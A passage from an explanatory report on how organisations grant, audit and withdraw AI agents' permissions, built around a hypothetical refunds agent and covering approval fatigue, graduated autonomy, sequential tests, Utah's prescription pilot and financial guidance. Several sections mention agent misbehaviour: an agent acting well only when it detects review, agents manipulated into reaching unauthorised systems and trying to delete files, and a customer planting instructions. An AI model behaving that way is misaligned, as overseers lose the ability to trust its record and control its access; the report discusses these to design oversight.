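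Green wrote about algorithms that advise officials, not agents that act, but his argument applies to the refunds desk. If a company lets an agent close accounts only because a clerk approves each closure, the case for allowing closures depends partly on the share of the agent's mistakes that the clerk catches. If nobody has measured that share, the approval step may do little except make the clerk responsible for the agent's mistakes. The later experiments support his doubts about routine approval, though the 59.6% in Yan's study shows that people aren't always such poor reviewers.

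### Alternatives to approving every act

A person can approve a plan instead of each step. A clerk reviewing an agent's plan to refund 40 customers for a recalled kettle might notice that two of them bought a toaster instead. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, although it doesn't show how many dangerous plans they catch. The agent may also depart from an approved plan, so the company's software would have to check each refund against the approved list and block any that isn't on it.

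Reviewing a sample lets a clerk spend longer on each case. Suppose the agent prepares 200 refunds a day, ten of them wrong, and a clerk has about 33 minutes for checking refunds. Assume a ten-second glance catches 13.6% of errors and a careful 100-second check catches 90%.

| How the clerk spends 33 minutes | Errors caught, on average | Error rate the clerk would see |
|---|---|---|
| Glances at all 200 | 1.4 | 0.7% |
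| Checks a random 20 carefully | 0.9 | 4.5% |
| Checks the 20 riskiest carefully, if they include half the errors | 4.5 | 22.5% |

Checking a random sample stops slightly fewer errors than glancing at every refund, but it gives a much better estimate of how often the agent is wrong. Glancing at everything would make the agent's error rate look like a seventh of the true rate. Checking the riskiest refunds stops the most errors, if the software can identify them, but it overstates the overall error rate. A company could divide the clerk's time between a random sample and the riskiest refunds.

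Interrupting the agent suits a long coding task, but it works for payments only if the company holds each one for a while before sending it.

Users could also set rules in advance. In Yan's study, a third group chose to allow, forbid or be asked about each of four kinds of act, such as spending money or deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions still came to them as prompts, and they approved 67% of the prompts for acts that went too far. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of those acts. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because some participants joined this group without random assignment, and those who had forbidden a kind of act never saw prompts about it. But letting people set rules doesn't ensure that they will decide in advance. On the refunds desk, a manager could set the rules instead and limit how many kinds of act may be set to "ask".

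Software might instead learn the rules from a person's past answers. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* describes a model that predicted people's data-sharing choices with about 85% accuracy. But about 90% of the participants had shared data that a task didn't need, so an accurate prediction can repeat a poor choice. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. If users approve 97% of prompts, software that approved everything would match their answers 97% of the time but provide no protection.

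The remaining option is to ask for approval only before rare, serious acts. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes three levels of control in OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites. Operator asked for confirmation before acts with real consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks entirely. The refunds company could let software enforce the limits, have an automated reviewer check ordinary refunds, and ask a clerk only about payments to new bank accounts. With three such requests a day instead of 200, the clerk could spend ten minutes on each and phone the customer.

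Fewer prompts didn't make Yan's participants more careful, so the company would still need to test its clerks with planted errors, set up so that no money can move. If the clerks refuse all of the first 20, their miss rate is probably below about 14%, which may be good enough for a $500 payment but not a $50,000 one.

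## When should permissions be widened, narrowed or withdrawn?

The refunds agent may begin by preparing refunds that a clerk checks before payment. If it makes few mistakes, the company will want to stop checking every refund, and if its work later gets worse, the company will want to resume those checks. Widening the permission too early lets costly errors through, while widening it too late wastes the clerks' time. The company should write the rules for widening and narrowing the permission before the agent starts, because otherwise it may decide based on how busy the clerks are that week rather than on the agent's record.

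### Promotion needs a record and a signature

Under the Digital Apprentice framework that Weber and Taneja proposed in June 2026, which grants permission skill by skill, an agent that writes good apologies could send them alone while clerks still approve its refunds. To move a skill up a tier, the agent needs both a good record and a person's authorisation. An agent moves out of the first tier, where it only observes, on a person's authorisation alone. Every later promotion follows this formula:

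Graduate(Lᵢ → Lᵢ₊₁) ⟺ (C1 ∧ C2) ∧ (¬SCORER ∨ Q1) ∧ (H_auth = 1)

Here ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". The company divides the agent's outputs for one skill into batches of equal size. For each batch it calculates the correction rate, which is the share of outputs that a person had to correct. The conditions are:

- C1: the latest batch has a lower correction rate than the batch three before it.
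- C2: the latest correction rate is no higher than a set limit.
- Q1: a large enough share of the latest batch reaches a set quality score. This applies only if the company has a validated way of scoring quality (SCORER).
- H_auth = 1: a person has explicitly authorised the promotion.

Suppose the limit on an agent's correction rate is 2%, and its rates over four successive batches are 6%, 4%, 3% and 1%. The rate has fallen with each batch and is now below the limit, so a manager may promote the agent. But requiring a falling rate would hold back an agent with a steady 1%, so the company should only require that the rate has not risen. The manager's approval is useful because a manager may know things that the record leaves out, such as a product recall due next week.

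The software demotes a skill without anyone's sign-off when the correction rate passes another limit, or when new cases look too different from those the agent has handled. To regain the permission, the agent must meet the whole formula again and get a new authorisation.

ARC, the September 2026 proposal for robots, counts hours instead of outputs. In Eide and Holt's example, a robot that delivers meals in a care home needs at least 400 supervised hours, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, before it may work with less supervision. It must also follow its fallback procedure at least 98% of the time and have no unresolved injury or near miss.

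Those limits allow one intervention in 400 hours. By the 3/*n* rule, even 400 hours without an intervention would support only the claim that the rate is below about 0.75 per 100 hours, which is three times the limit. The robot would need to run for about 1,200 hours without an intervention to show that it meets the standard.

*Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes a similar ladder. Software scores an agent from 0 to 100 over its last 50 actions and assigns it one of four tiers, from read-only access to full access with checks only afterwards. Accuracy makes up a quarter of the score, so an agent with perfect marks for everything else could reach the 96 points needed for full access with an accuracy mark of only 84. A separate minimum for safety guards against some dangerous behaviour, but it may not stop an agent that stays within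 its permissions and often refunds the wrong amount.

None of the three papers reports testing its promotion rules in a deployment. Weber and Taneja's pilot only compared written answers. The care home is an illustration, and Eide and Holt call their thresholds informed proposals that should be revised using evidence from deployment.

### How many correct acts are enough?

Suppose the company would let the agent send refunds alone if its error rate were 1%, but not if it were 5%. The company accepts a 5% risk of promoting an agent with the higher error rate and a 5% risk of rejecting one with the lower rate. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a sequential test for such choices, which lets the company check the results after every act and stop testing as soon as they are clear enough to decide.

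The test compares how well the two error rates explain the record. A correct act is about 1.042 times as likely from the good agent (0.99/0.95), and an error is a fifth as likely (0.01/0.05). The company multiplies these factors together as the acts come in. The agent passes when the product reaches 19 (0.95/0.05) and fails when it falls to 1/19.

An agent with no errors passes after 72 acts, because 1.042 to the power of 72 is just over 19. Each error divides the product by five, which takes about 39 more correct acts to make up.

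| Errors so far | Correct acts needed to pass | Agent fails if the latest error comes within |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | – |
| 1 | 111 | – |
| 2 | 150 | the first 8 acts |
| 3 | 189 | the first 48 acts |
| 4 | 228 | the first 88 acts |

The test takes roughly 110 acts on average if the true error rate is 1%, and roughly 80 if it is 5%. A fixed-length test with the same risks would need about 180 acts. It would also lose its guarantee if a manager stopped it as soon as the results looked good.

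An agent that passes may still have an error rate above 1%. Seventy-two correct acts in a row support only the claim that the rate is below about 4%, and an agent with a true rate of 2.5% has roughly an even chance of passing. That may be enough for $50 refunds, because in the earlier example a $2 check on each refund stops being worth its cost once the error rate is below about 4.4%. It is far from enough for account closures, which lost the company money even at a 1% error rate.

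### When the approval record flatters the agent

The sequential test works only if somebody notices the errors. Suppose 5% of the agent's refunds are wrong and the clerks catch 13.6% of those, the rate at which testers refused dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. The clerks would then reject only about 0.7% of all refunds. An agent that should fail the test would pass it about 99% of the time, and a longer record of the same kind would make the company more confident in that wrong result.

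The same fault can affect any score built on approvals. AWS's design caps an agent's safety score based on how often people reject its proposals, so a 30% rejection rate caps the score at 70. With these clerks, the cap for the 5% agent would be 99.3.

An independent audit gives the company a better record. A second reviewer takes a random sample of refunds and checks each one against the original order, without seeing the first reviewer's decision. At 100 seconds each, 72 checks take two hours. If the auditor catches 90% of errors, the risk of promoting the agent with a 5% error rate is about 8%, not much above the intended 5%.

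The company can also test its reviewers by planting errors. If the clerks catch 14% of planted errors and reject 0.7% of real refunds, the agent's true error rate is probably about 0.7/14, or 5%. This estimate is rough, because if the 14% came from catching 7 of 50 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 6% to 27%, which puts the agent's error rate between about 3% and 12%. The estimate will also be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. The calculation assumes the clerks never reject correct refunds, so an auditor should check a sample of rejections too.

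Outcome checks use later events, such as a complaint, a disputed payment or a parcel that never comes back, to find errors. They can reveal an error that every reviewer missed, but the evidence arrives late and is uneven. Customers often complain when they wrongly lose $50 but usually don't when they wrongly gain it. The company therefore needs audits even if complaints are rare.

### Moving an agent back down

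An agent should lose its permission at once for some errors, and for others only when they become frequent. If an agent sends 200 refunds a day with an error rate of 1%, it makes about two errors a day, so a rule that demoted it after any error would demote a good agent on most days. But an agent that sends one customer's address to another customer should lose its permission at once, because even a single case is serious.

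Eide and Holt build this distinction into ARC. A minor departure from procedure goes into the log and counts against the robot's record. A minor injury or near miss suspends the permission, and an injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, revokes it.

Demotion should usually be faster than promotion, because wrongly demoting a good agent creates some unnecessary checking for the company, while failing to demote a bad one exposes customers to its errors until somebody acts. AWS requires a higher score to enter a tier than to stay in it, since small changes in the score could otherwise move an agent up and down every day.

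How quickly the company detects a decline in the agent's work depends on how much it still checks after promotion. Suppose it audits 10% of the 200 daily refunds, and an update raises the error rate from 1% to 5%. A sequential test started that day would typically need about 80 audited refunds, or four days, to detect the change. By then the agent would have sent about 800 refunds, 40 of them wrong, costing $2,000. For acts with more expensive errors, the company needs a larger sample or a lower cap on the total.

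An organization can narrow an agent's permissions without stopping it. In an abnormal market, the trading agent in Shajari's example might trade with smaller limits, need a person's approval, or only make recommendations. The refunds agent's limit could drop from $50 to $20, or the agent could go back to preparing refunds for a clerk. AWS also restores the last version of the agent that worked well, which addresses the fault as well as limiting its effects.

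Weber and Taneja consider that a correction rate may rise because the agent has got worse, because the people directing it have changed how they work, or because the standard for judging it has moved. If the company shortened its returns period on Monday, clerks will correct drafts on Tuesday that would have been right the week before. Restoring review is still sensible, but the remedy is to update the agent's instructions.

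A company should also watch the individual scores behind the average. In Weber and Taneja's pilot, a move to unfamiliar topics lowered the mean quality score only from 0.957 to 0.930, but the score for giving a clear, realistic next step was just 0.770. The pilot was small, but the average at the refunds desk could easily stay high in the same way if replies remained polite while the refund amounts became wrong.

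### Which changes reset the record?

When the agent or its work changes, the company has to decide how much of the agent's record still counts. Discarding the whole record after every small edit would keep the agent on probation forever. Shajari proposes listing the evidence each permission depends on, so that the company reviews only the permissions a change could affect.

| Change | What the old record still supports | Response |
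|---|---|---|
| New model | Very little | Return to review, rerun saved claims and start a new test |
| New tool that edits bank details | Refunds, if the agent can't reach the tool while handling them | Test edits separately |
| New instruction about gift cards | Other claims, if a spot check finds no change | Review every gift-card claim |
| Product recall | Ordinary claims | Review every recall claim |

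The spot check matters because changing a model's instructions can have unexpected effects. For example, a sentence about gift cards might also make the agent stricter about store credit. AWS therefore reruns its tests after every change to an agent's prompt, configuration or tools. The tests include attempts to manipulate the agent, and a single unauthorised tool call during any of these attempts blocks the release.

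Agents that learn on the job are harder to handle because they change between software releases. ARC sets a lower ceiling for robots that learn on site than for those with fixed software, and a still lower one for robots that learn from a whole fleet. The Digital Apprentice stores each correction and uses it within hours, so it has changed slightly by the end of a test. That is a reason to judge it on recent batches and keep auditing it after promotion.

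Even when nothing changes, success on easy acts doesn't justify permission for hard ones. Suppose an agent gets 0.5% of routine claims and 20% of unusual ones wrong. If only two of its first 72 claims are unusual, it has about a 45% chance of handling all 72 correctly and passing the test. The company would then let it decide unusual claims alone after seeing it handle only two. The company needs a separate record for each kind of claim, even though the rarer kinds may stay under review for months.

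### An agent that behaves well only under review

An agent that can recognise a test might also recognise when its actions are being reviewed, for example because a tool waits for approval, and behave well only then. Training could unintentionally produce this pattern if it rewarded good behaviour mainly where reviewers were looking.

Suppose an agent gets 1% of refunds wrong under review and 10% wrong when it sends them itself. It would pass the sequential test as easily as an agent with a 1% error rate everywhere, no matter how many supervised refunds the company collected. The company needs evidence from actions the agent takes when it sees no sign of review.

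To hide audits from the agent, the payment system could hold every refund for 30 minutes, choose which ones to audit only after the agent has submitted them, and give the agent the same response in every case. Hiding the promotion itself is harder, since the agent's instructions or tools may change when it no longer needs approval. The company should therefore check every refund for a while after promotion, even though the agent no longer waits for the result.

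This method can catch a general decline in quality, but it could miss an act that occurs once in 50,000 refunds or only in unusual circumstances. Anthropic's audits before release similarly missed misbehaviour that the company found later. Spending caps and tool restrictions should stay in place after promotion because they limit the harm even if the agent's good record was unrepresentative.

### Could an outside body certify an agent?

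A company that buys an agent might prefer not to build the agent's whole track record from scratch. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose an autonomy certificate that would cap an agent's autonomy level. A government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a commercial firm could issue it.

The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument backed by evidence that the agent operates at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The autonomy case is modelled on a safety case, which sets out what a system must achieve to count as safe, why it achieves this, and where the argument applies. The issuer would run its own private tests before granting the certificate or asking for changes. Other developers and agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata.

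The certificate would lapse if the agent or its working environment changed. This rule is sensible but awkward for ordinary products. A refunds company that connects a certified agent to its own payment system changes the agent's environment on the first day. Either the issuer has to test the agent for each customer, or the certificate has to cover a range of environments that includes systems the issuer has never seen.

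A more basic obstacle, according to Feng, McDonald and Zhang, is that nobody has an established way to measure autonomy. They propose a method, the assisted evaluation, but have only outlined it. Commercial issuers might also be lenient with the developers who pay them.

A certificate would also not show whether an agent is competent. An agent that always asks for approval might earn a low level even if half its proposals are wrong. The level can also reveal little about risk. In the proposal's own example, an agent that can earn money as soon as a user clicks "approve" may be about as risky as one that needs no click. The refunds company could learn from a certificate when to expect questions from the agent, but not how often its refunds are right.

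### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has given staged permission for an AI system from Doctronic, a health-technology company, to renew existing prescriptions. State and federal law don't technically allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

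The stages appear in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed the agreement in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. The system may renew prescriptions for 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start or change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complex cases to a physician.

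| Phase | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Phase 2 is a good feature because it tests the system after it starts acting alone but while physicians still see every case. The conditions for moving between phases are weaker. The agreement lists measures such as how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no pass marks for them. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) adds that the system must show "consistent safety" before phase 2, but officials must still decide what that means. The phases include no rule for returning to an earlier phase, though the state can end the agreement at any time.

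Phase 1's 250 patients are also few for a list of 192 drugs that runs from vitamin D to the blood thinner apixaban, averaging little more than one patient per drug. If one patient in 1,000 suffered a serious error, there would be about a 78% chance that phase 1 included no such case. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports a stricter rule of 250 reviewed prescriptions in each class of drug, which would mean 2,250 reviews for the nine classes on the list, but the agreement's figure is for patients in total.

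Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In most of the other 9%, the reviewer wanted more information, but a second physician thought the renewal appropriate without it. Overall, 97% of the recommendations had approval from at least one physician. Reviewers judged 31% of the system's refusals to renew overly cautious.

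There are three reasons to be cautious about the 97% figure. A second physician examined only the disagreements, so the extra review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review. The reviewers also judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered, so if a patient left out an important diagnosis, both the system and the reviewer could miss it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the pilot should depend on access to patients' existing health records, which would provide an independent check on what patients report.

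After findings that the system was too cautious, Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This might help patients, but the 91% describes cases that the cautious system classed as safe. The newly approved cases would be ones it used to pass to a physician, so they need their own period of full review.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet. Outside testers had found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate manipulation by users. Seven months in, the pilot was still in phase 1. Fierce Healthcare reports that physicians will check only 10% of cases in phase 2, but the agreement requires them to check every case. If the 10% figure is right, phase 2 would produce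 about 100 reviews instead of 1,000 and lose most of its value as a test.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and it argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every decision. That review addresses the board's concern in phase 1 but not in phase 3, when most patients will receive a renewal that no physician has seen. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the experiment had grown to include pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI.

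### California's driverless cars

California has used staged permission for longer and has had to reverse it. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with a safety driver, testing them without one, and offering them for public use. A permit can limit where and when the cars drive. In 2021 the department let the company Cruise carry the public in driverless cars in parts of San Francisco, but only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. and at no more than 30 miles an hour.

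In August 2023 another state agency allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides in the city at all hours, despite the fire department's complaints that driverless cars had obstructed its crews. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the Department of Motor Vehicles had the company halve its driverless fleet while it investigated. In October a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her while pulling over. The department suspended both of Cruise's driverless permits but let it keep testing with safety drivers.

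Narrowing the permission in August had not been enough, but because the permits were separate, the department could withdraw the most dangerous part in October without ending all testing. It said it suspended the permits mainly because the cars weren't safe for the public and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Regulators who rely on a company's own reports can't restrict its system promptly if those reports leave out the worst failures.

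## Who decides what an agent may do, and who answers for it?

California's regulators depended on Cruise for facts about its cars. A company that deploys an AI agent depends on the agent's developer in much the same way, and the developer knows little about the company's customers. Three parties usually share the decision about what an agent may do. The developer sets default permissions and their upper limits, the deployer assigns the agent its tasks, and the user approves particular acts or broadens the agent's permissions within the limits set by the other two.

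### Three decisions behind one refund

The developer of the refunds agent might make it ask before every payment by default, and let the company change that setting. The developer might also block the agent from editing its own logs, a restriction the company can't remove. The company might then let the agent send refunds of up to $50 without asking. A clerk who is tired of prompts about recalled kettles may tell the agent to stop asking about them, but shouldn't be able to raise the $50 limit to $500.

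| Party | What it decides | What it knows best | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Defaults and ceilings | How it trained and tested the model, and when the model will change | The returns policy, the customers and the cost of a mistake |
| Deployer | Which acts, accounts and amounts | What a wrong act costs and how well its clerks do the work | Weaknesses the developer has found, and what the next update will change |
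| User | Whether to allow an act, once or from now on | The case at hand | What else the agent can reach, and what an approval will set off |

Users can give an agent more authority than they realise. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* describes a person who asks an assistant for help baking a chocolate cake tonight. The assistant works out the ingredients, finds vendors and orders what's needed for delivery, though the request didn't mention spending money. The user may be delighted, or may have wanted only a recipe. A deployer can avoid this misunderstanding by requiring the user's confirmation before the first purchase.

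Only the deployer can compare a new system with the way the deployer already works. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, gives an example in the June draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). A large bank expected a new machine-learning model to improve its trading business. In the bank's tests, the model did not consistently beat the older, non-AI one, and its training data did not represent the data it would process in use, so the bank postponed it. The model's developers could have reported excellent scores without discovering either problem.

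The deployer also has gaps in what it knows. UK Finance, a trade body for banks, told the FSB in July 2026 that firms can manage AI risks, and prove they comply with the rules, only if providers give them enough information. It added that AI increasingly comes in products that firms did not buy as AI. If an update adds an agent to the refunds company's bookkeeping software, the company may not know it has an agent whose permissions it should set.

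### What a contract can settle

A contract can require the developer to share what it knows. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies that buy agents, suggests including an "authorized action profile" in the technical requirements. The profile lists the agent's purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and which acts it may perform alone, which need approval and which are prohibited. The refunds company's profile might allow refunds of up to $50 to the original card, require approval for a new bank account, and prohibit account closures.

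Mayer Brown also recommends contract terms on spending caps, rollback, and logs detailed enough to show whether the agent stayed within its profile. The terms should make clear that acting outside the profile is a breach and specify who pays for any resulting harm.

Because an agent can make mistakes without leaving its profile, the company also needs a promise about the error rate, and the contract has to say how the parties will measure it. Suppose the developer promises an error rate of no more than 1%, and the parties agree that six or more errors in 300 audited refunds is a breach. An agent with an error rate of exactly 1% would fail this test about 8% of the time, while one with a rate of 2% would pass it about 45% of the time. A larger sample would make both wrong results less likely, but the company would have to pay for more audits.

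Liability caps can matter more than any of these promises. In an earlier example, an agent that misread a rule sent 40 wrong refunds a day and cost the company $60,000 in a month. If the contract limits the developer's liability to a year's fees of $24,000, the company bears at least $36,000 of that loss even if the developer admits fault. Setting a daily limit on refunds would protect the company better than a lawsuit.

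The contract should also cover updates, because a new model can make old test results worthless. The company could ask for 30 days' notice and the right to keep the old version while it reruns its saved claims through the new one. A small company may not get these terms from a large developer, in which case it should let the agent do less.

### The FSB withdraws the "synthetic employee"

The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. It contains 12 voluntary practices for financial institutions, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB strengthened the parts on agents after the June draft, citing the responses to the draft, financial institutions' growing interest in agents, and the distinct risks and controls that agents involve.

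Under the final guidance, more intensive human oversight is critical in higher-risk uses, and firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval. These triggers work best as conditions that software can check. The June draft suggested some, such as approval by one or two people for transactions above a certain value, and approval for steps outside the agent's original task. The refunds company might require approval for any payment above $50, any new bank account, and a customer's third refund in a month. These triggers don't depend on the agent noticing that a claim is odd, which agents often fail to do, but they miss odd claims that meet none of the conditions.

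The FSB also removed the draft's suggestion that, as firms use more agents, they adapt their human resources controls "in a way that treats them as synthetic employees". It now warns instead that agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes a further warning that agents' actions and capabilities can change over time, especially when they gain new tools or receive new prompts.

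Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) note in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents* that safety researchers have long worried about the problem in the first warning, that a system may take an instruction too literally or overlook its context. For example, a refunds agent told to clear the queue by Friday might approve every request. The final guidance also includes a life insurer's test in which people could manipulate agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete data files.

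Some had asked for the removal, but UK Finance wanted the FSB only to make clear that the phrase was an illustration. Some human resources controls suit agents, such as a named manager, a record of who granted each permission, and an end date for access. They aren't enough by themselves, because an agent lacks most of the other restraints on a clerk.

The guidance leaves firms to decide which person is responsible. MSP Advisory, a consultancy, objected that the draft held institutions accountable for AI they had not built without specifying which individual was accountable. The draft asks firms to document the responsible staff at each stage, and it defines meaningful oversight as oversight by people with the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. By that standard, a refunds clerk who can't pause the agent, or who loses a bonus for slow work, is the wrong person to name.

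### Official advice on agents

Several other public bodies have published non-binding advice. Under Singapore's framework, organisations should limit an agent's risks in advance, keep people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and prepare users for their own responsibilities. It covers the whole arrangement between developer, deployer and user. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the guide that five countries' cybersecurity authorities published in May, treats the agent mainly as a security risk and is more restrictive.

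The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on a narrower problem. In February 2026, it launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how to identify agents and authorise what they do. The centre asked, among other things, how an agent can prove that it acts on a particular person's behalf, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions a task will need.

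| Advice | Written for | Approach to permission |
|---|---|---|
| FSB's final guidance | Financial institutions | Set risk-based triggers for human approval |
| Singapore's framework | Organisations deploying agents | Limit autonomy and access, and require approval at important checkpoints |
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents | Start with low-risk tasks and avoid broad access |
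| NIST's concept paper | Developers and users of identity systems | Link each agent, and what it does, to someone's authority |

The four fit together fairly well. The refunds company could use the FSB's triggers to decide when a clerk must approve a payment. It could then use the kind of identity system NIST is studying to prove which clerk approved it. None of the four gives an error rate at which a company may stop reviewing an agent's actions.

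Voluntary advice can still have legal effects. A contract may require a developer to follow it, and a court may consider it when deciding whether a company took reasonable care. Following the advice doesn't excuse a company from obeying the law, as the FSB's draft makes clear.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its human oversight requirements apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include certain systems used in employment, education, credit, essential services and policing, as well as safety components in some regulated products. An agent that handles retail refunds is probably not classed as high-risk.

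The Act's list of high-risk systems covers AI systems that allocate tasks according to workers' individual behaviour or traits, or that monitor and evaluate their performance. A system at the refunds desk that uses each clerk's record to send the hardest claims to the most accurate clerk could therefore be high-risk, even though the agent that pays the refunds is not.

Article 14 of the Act requires the "provider" of a high-risk system, usually its developer, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must be able, as far as is appropriate, to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, guard against automation bias, override it and stop it.

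Article 26 requires deployers to use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

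A deployer can also take on the developer's duties. If the refunds company buys a general-purpose agent and uses it to rate clerks for promotion, it has given the agent a high-risk purpose. The Act then treats the company as the provider, with a provider's design duties.

Neither article generally requires a person to approve every act. They require effective oversight but don't set the share of errors an overseer must catch. A trained clerk with full authority to refuse may still approve most bad acts, so a company that wants to show its oversight is effective should measure what share of bad acts its clerks catch, even though the Act doesn't name that test.

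The EU has also postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as employment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a deployer in Europe still has to follow data protection, employment and consumer law.

### Acts that the law keeps for people

Some laws reserve an act for people however well an agent performs it. California's 2026 ban on AI-only firing decisions requires a person to take part in the decision. A 2025 Illinois law goes further and reserves therapy itself for licensed professionals. They may use AI for administrative work and some other support, but an AI system may not provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions.

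One argument for such laws is that a serious decision needs somebody who can answer for it, even if an agent would never make a mistake. A dismissed clerk can ask a manager for reasons, produce evidence and challenge the manager's account in court. An agent can generate reasons, but it has no duty to the clerk and nothing to lose if those reasons are false.

A second argument is that people may not know how often an agent gives harmful advice to suicidal patients, and one popular model could repeat the same mistake with thousands of them. Finally, a flat prohibition is easier to enforce than a limit on error rates. An inspector can ask who decided on a dismissal, but checking an error rate requires data that the company holds.

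The main objection is that people make mistakes too. If clerks wrongly close eight accounts in every 1,000 and an agent would wrongly close five, reserving closures for clerks means three more customers in every 1,000 wrongly lose their accounts. For therapy, the alternative to an AI system may be a long wait or no treatment, so a ban can harm patients even if human therapists are better.

A right of appeal might provide much of the accountability without reserving the first decision for a person. The FSB's draft lists "contestability", such as letting a customer appeal an AI system's refusal of a loan, as a form of human oversight in its own right. An appeal works for a loan that the bank can still grant next week, but less well for a clerk who has lost a month's pay or a patient who has already followed dangerous advice.

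Reserving a decision for a manager can also become a formality if the manager signs whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem in a 2023 case about Schufa, a German credit agency. EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. Schufa calculated people's credit scores automatically, and lenders made the final decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. By that reasoning, a manager's signature doesn't necessarily turn a software recommendation into a human decision.

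The two main arguments for reserving an act for humans support different kinds of law. If legislators reserve it because nobody has shown that agents can do it safely, they should specify what evidence would lift the restriction, or allow supervised trials, as Utah did with prescriptions. If they reserve it because the affected person deserves a human decision-maker, better test results don't justify lifting the restriction, and the law has to ensure that the decision-maker has the time, information and authority to decide.

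### When an agent promises too much

The refunds agent may pay out no more than $50, but it can also write emails. Suppose it tells a customer that the company will refund her faulty $400 oven, and she ships the oven back at her own expense. The payment system correctly blocks the refund, but the company may still owe her the money.

Lawyers distinguish two ways a representative can bind an organisation. Actual authority comes from what the organisation has told or allowed the representative to do. Apparent authority comes from something the organisation has said or done that leads an outsider to reasonably believe the representative has authority. A limit that the outsider doesn't know about reduces actual authority but not apparent authority.

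The 1964 English case *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* shows the difference. A property company's board let one director, Mr Kapoor, act as managing director without appointing him to the post. He hired architects, and the company refused to pay them. The Court of Appeal held that the company had to pay, because the board had let him appear to have a managing director's usual powers.

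These rules were developed for people and fit software awkwardly. Actual authority, for example, depends partly on what the representative reasonably believes the organisation wants. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, takes the view that a computer program can't be an agent in the legal sense and is instead a tool of the person who uses it. On that view, the company itself sent the email about the oven. Most American states also have a statute that allows automated systems to form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions.

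Under either route, the company's conduct towards the customer matters more than its internal limits. The table applies the general principles to the refunds desk, but the outcome of a real case would depend on local law and the details.

| What the agent does | What the customer could see | Is the company likely to be bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Promises $40 for a broken kettle | An ordinary reply from the refunds desk | Yes, since the promise is within the agent's permission |
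| Promises $400 for a faulty oven | The same, with no mention of the $50 limit | Quite possibly, through apparent authority |
| Promises $400 for a faulty oven | A clear notice that a clerk must confirm refunds above $50 | Probably not, until a clerk confirms it |
| Promises $40,000 for a kettle | A figure that is obviously wrong | No, because no reasonable customer would believe it |
| Promises $400 after the customer plants instructions | The customer's own trick | No, because the customer knows that the company didn't agree |

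Besides being authorized, the promise must be legally enforceable, and a bare promise of a gift often isn't. The customer with the oven has a stronger claim because she relied on the email when she paid for shipping, and consumer law may entitle her to a refund anyway.

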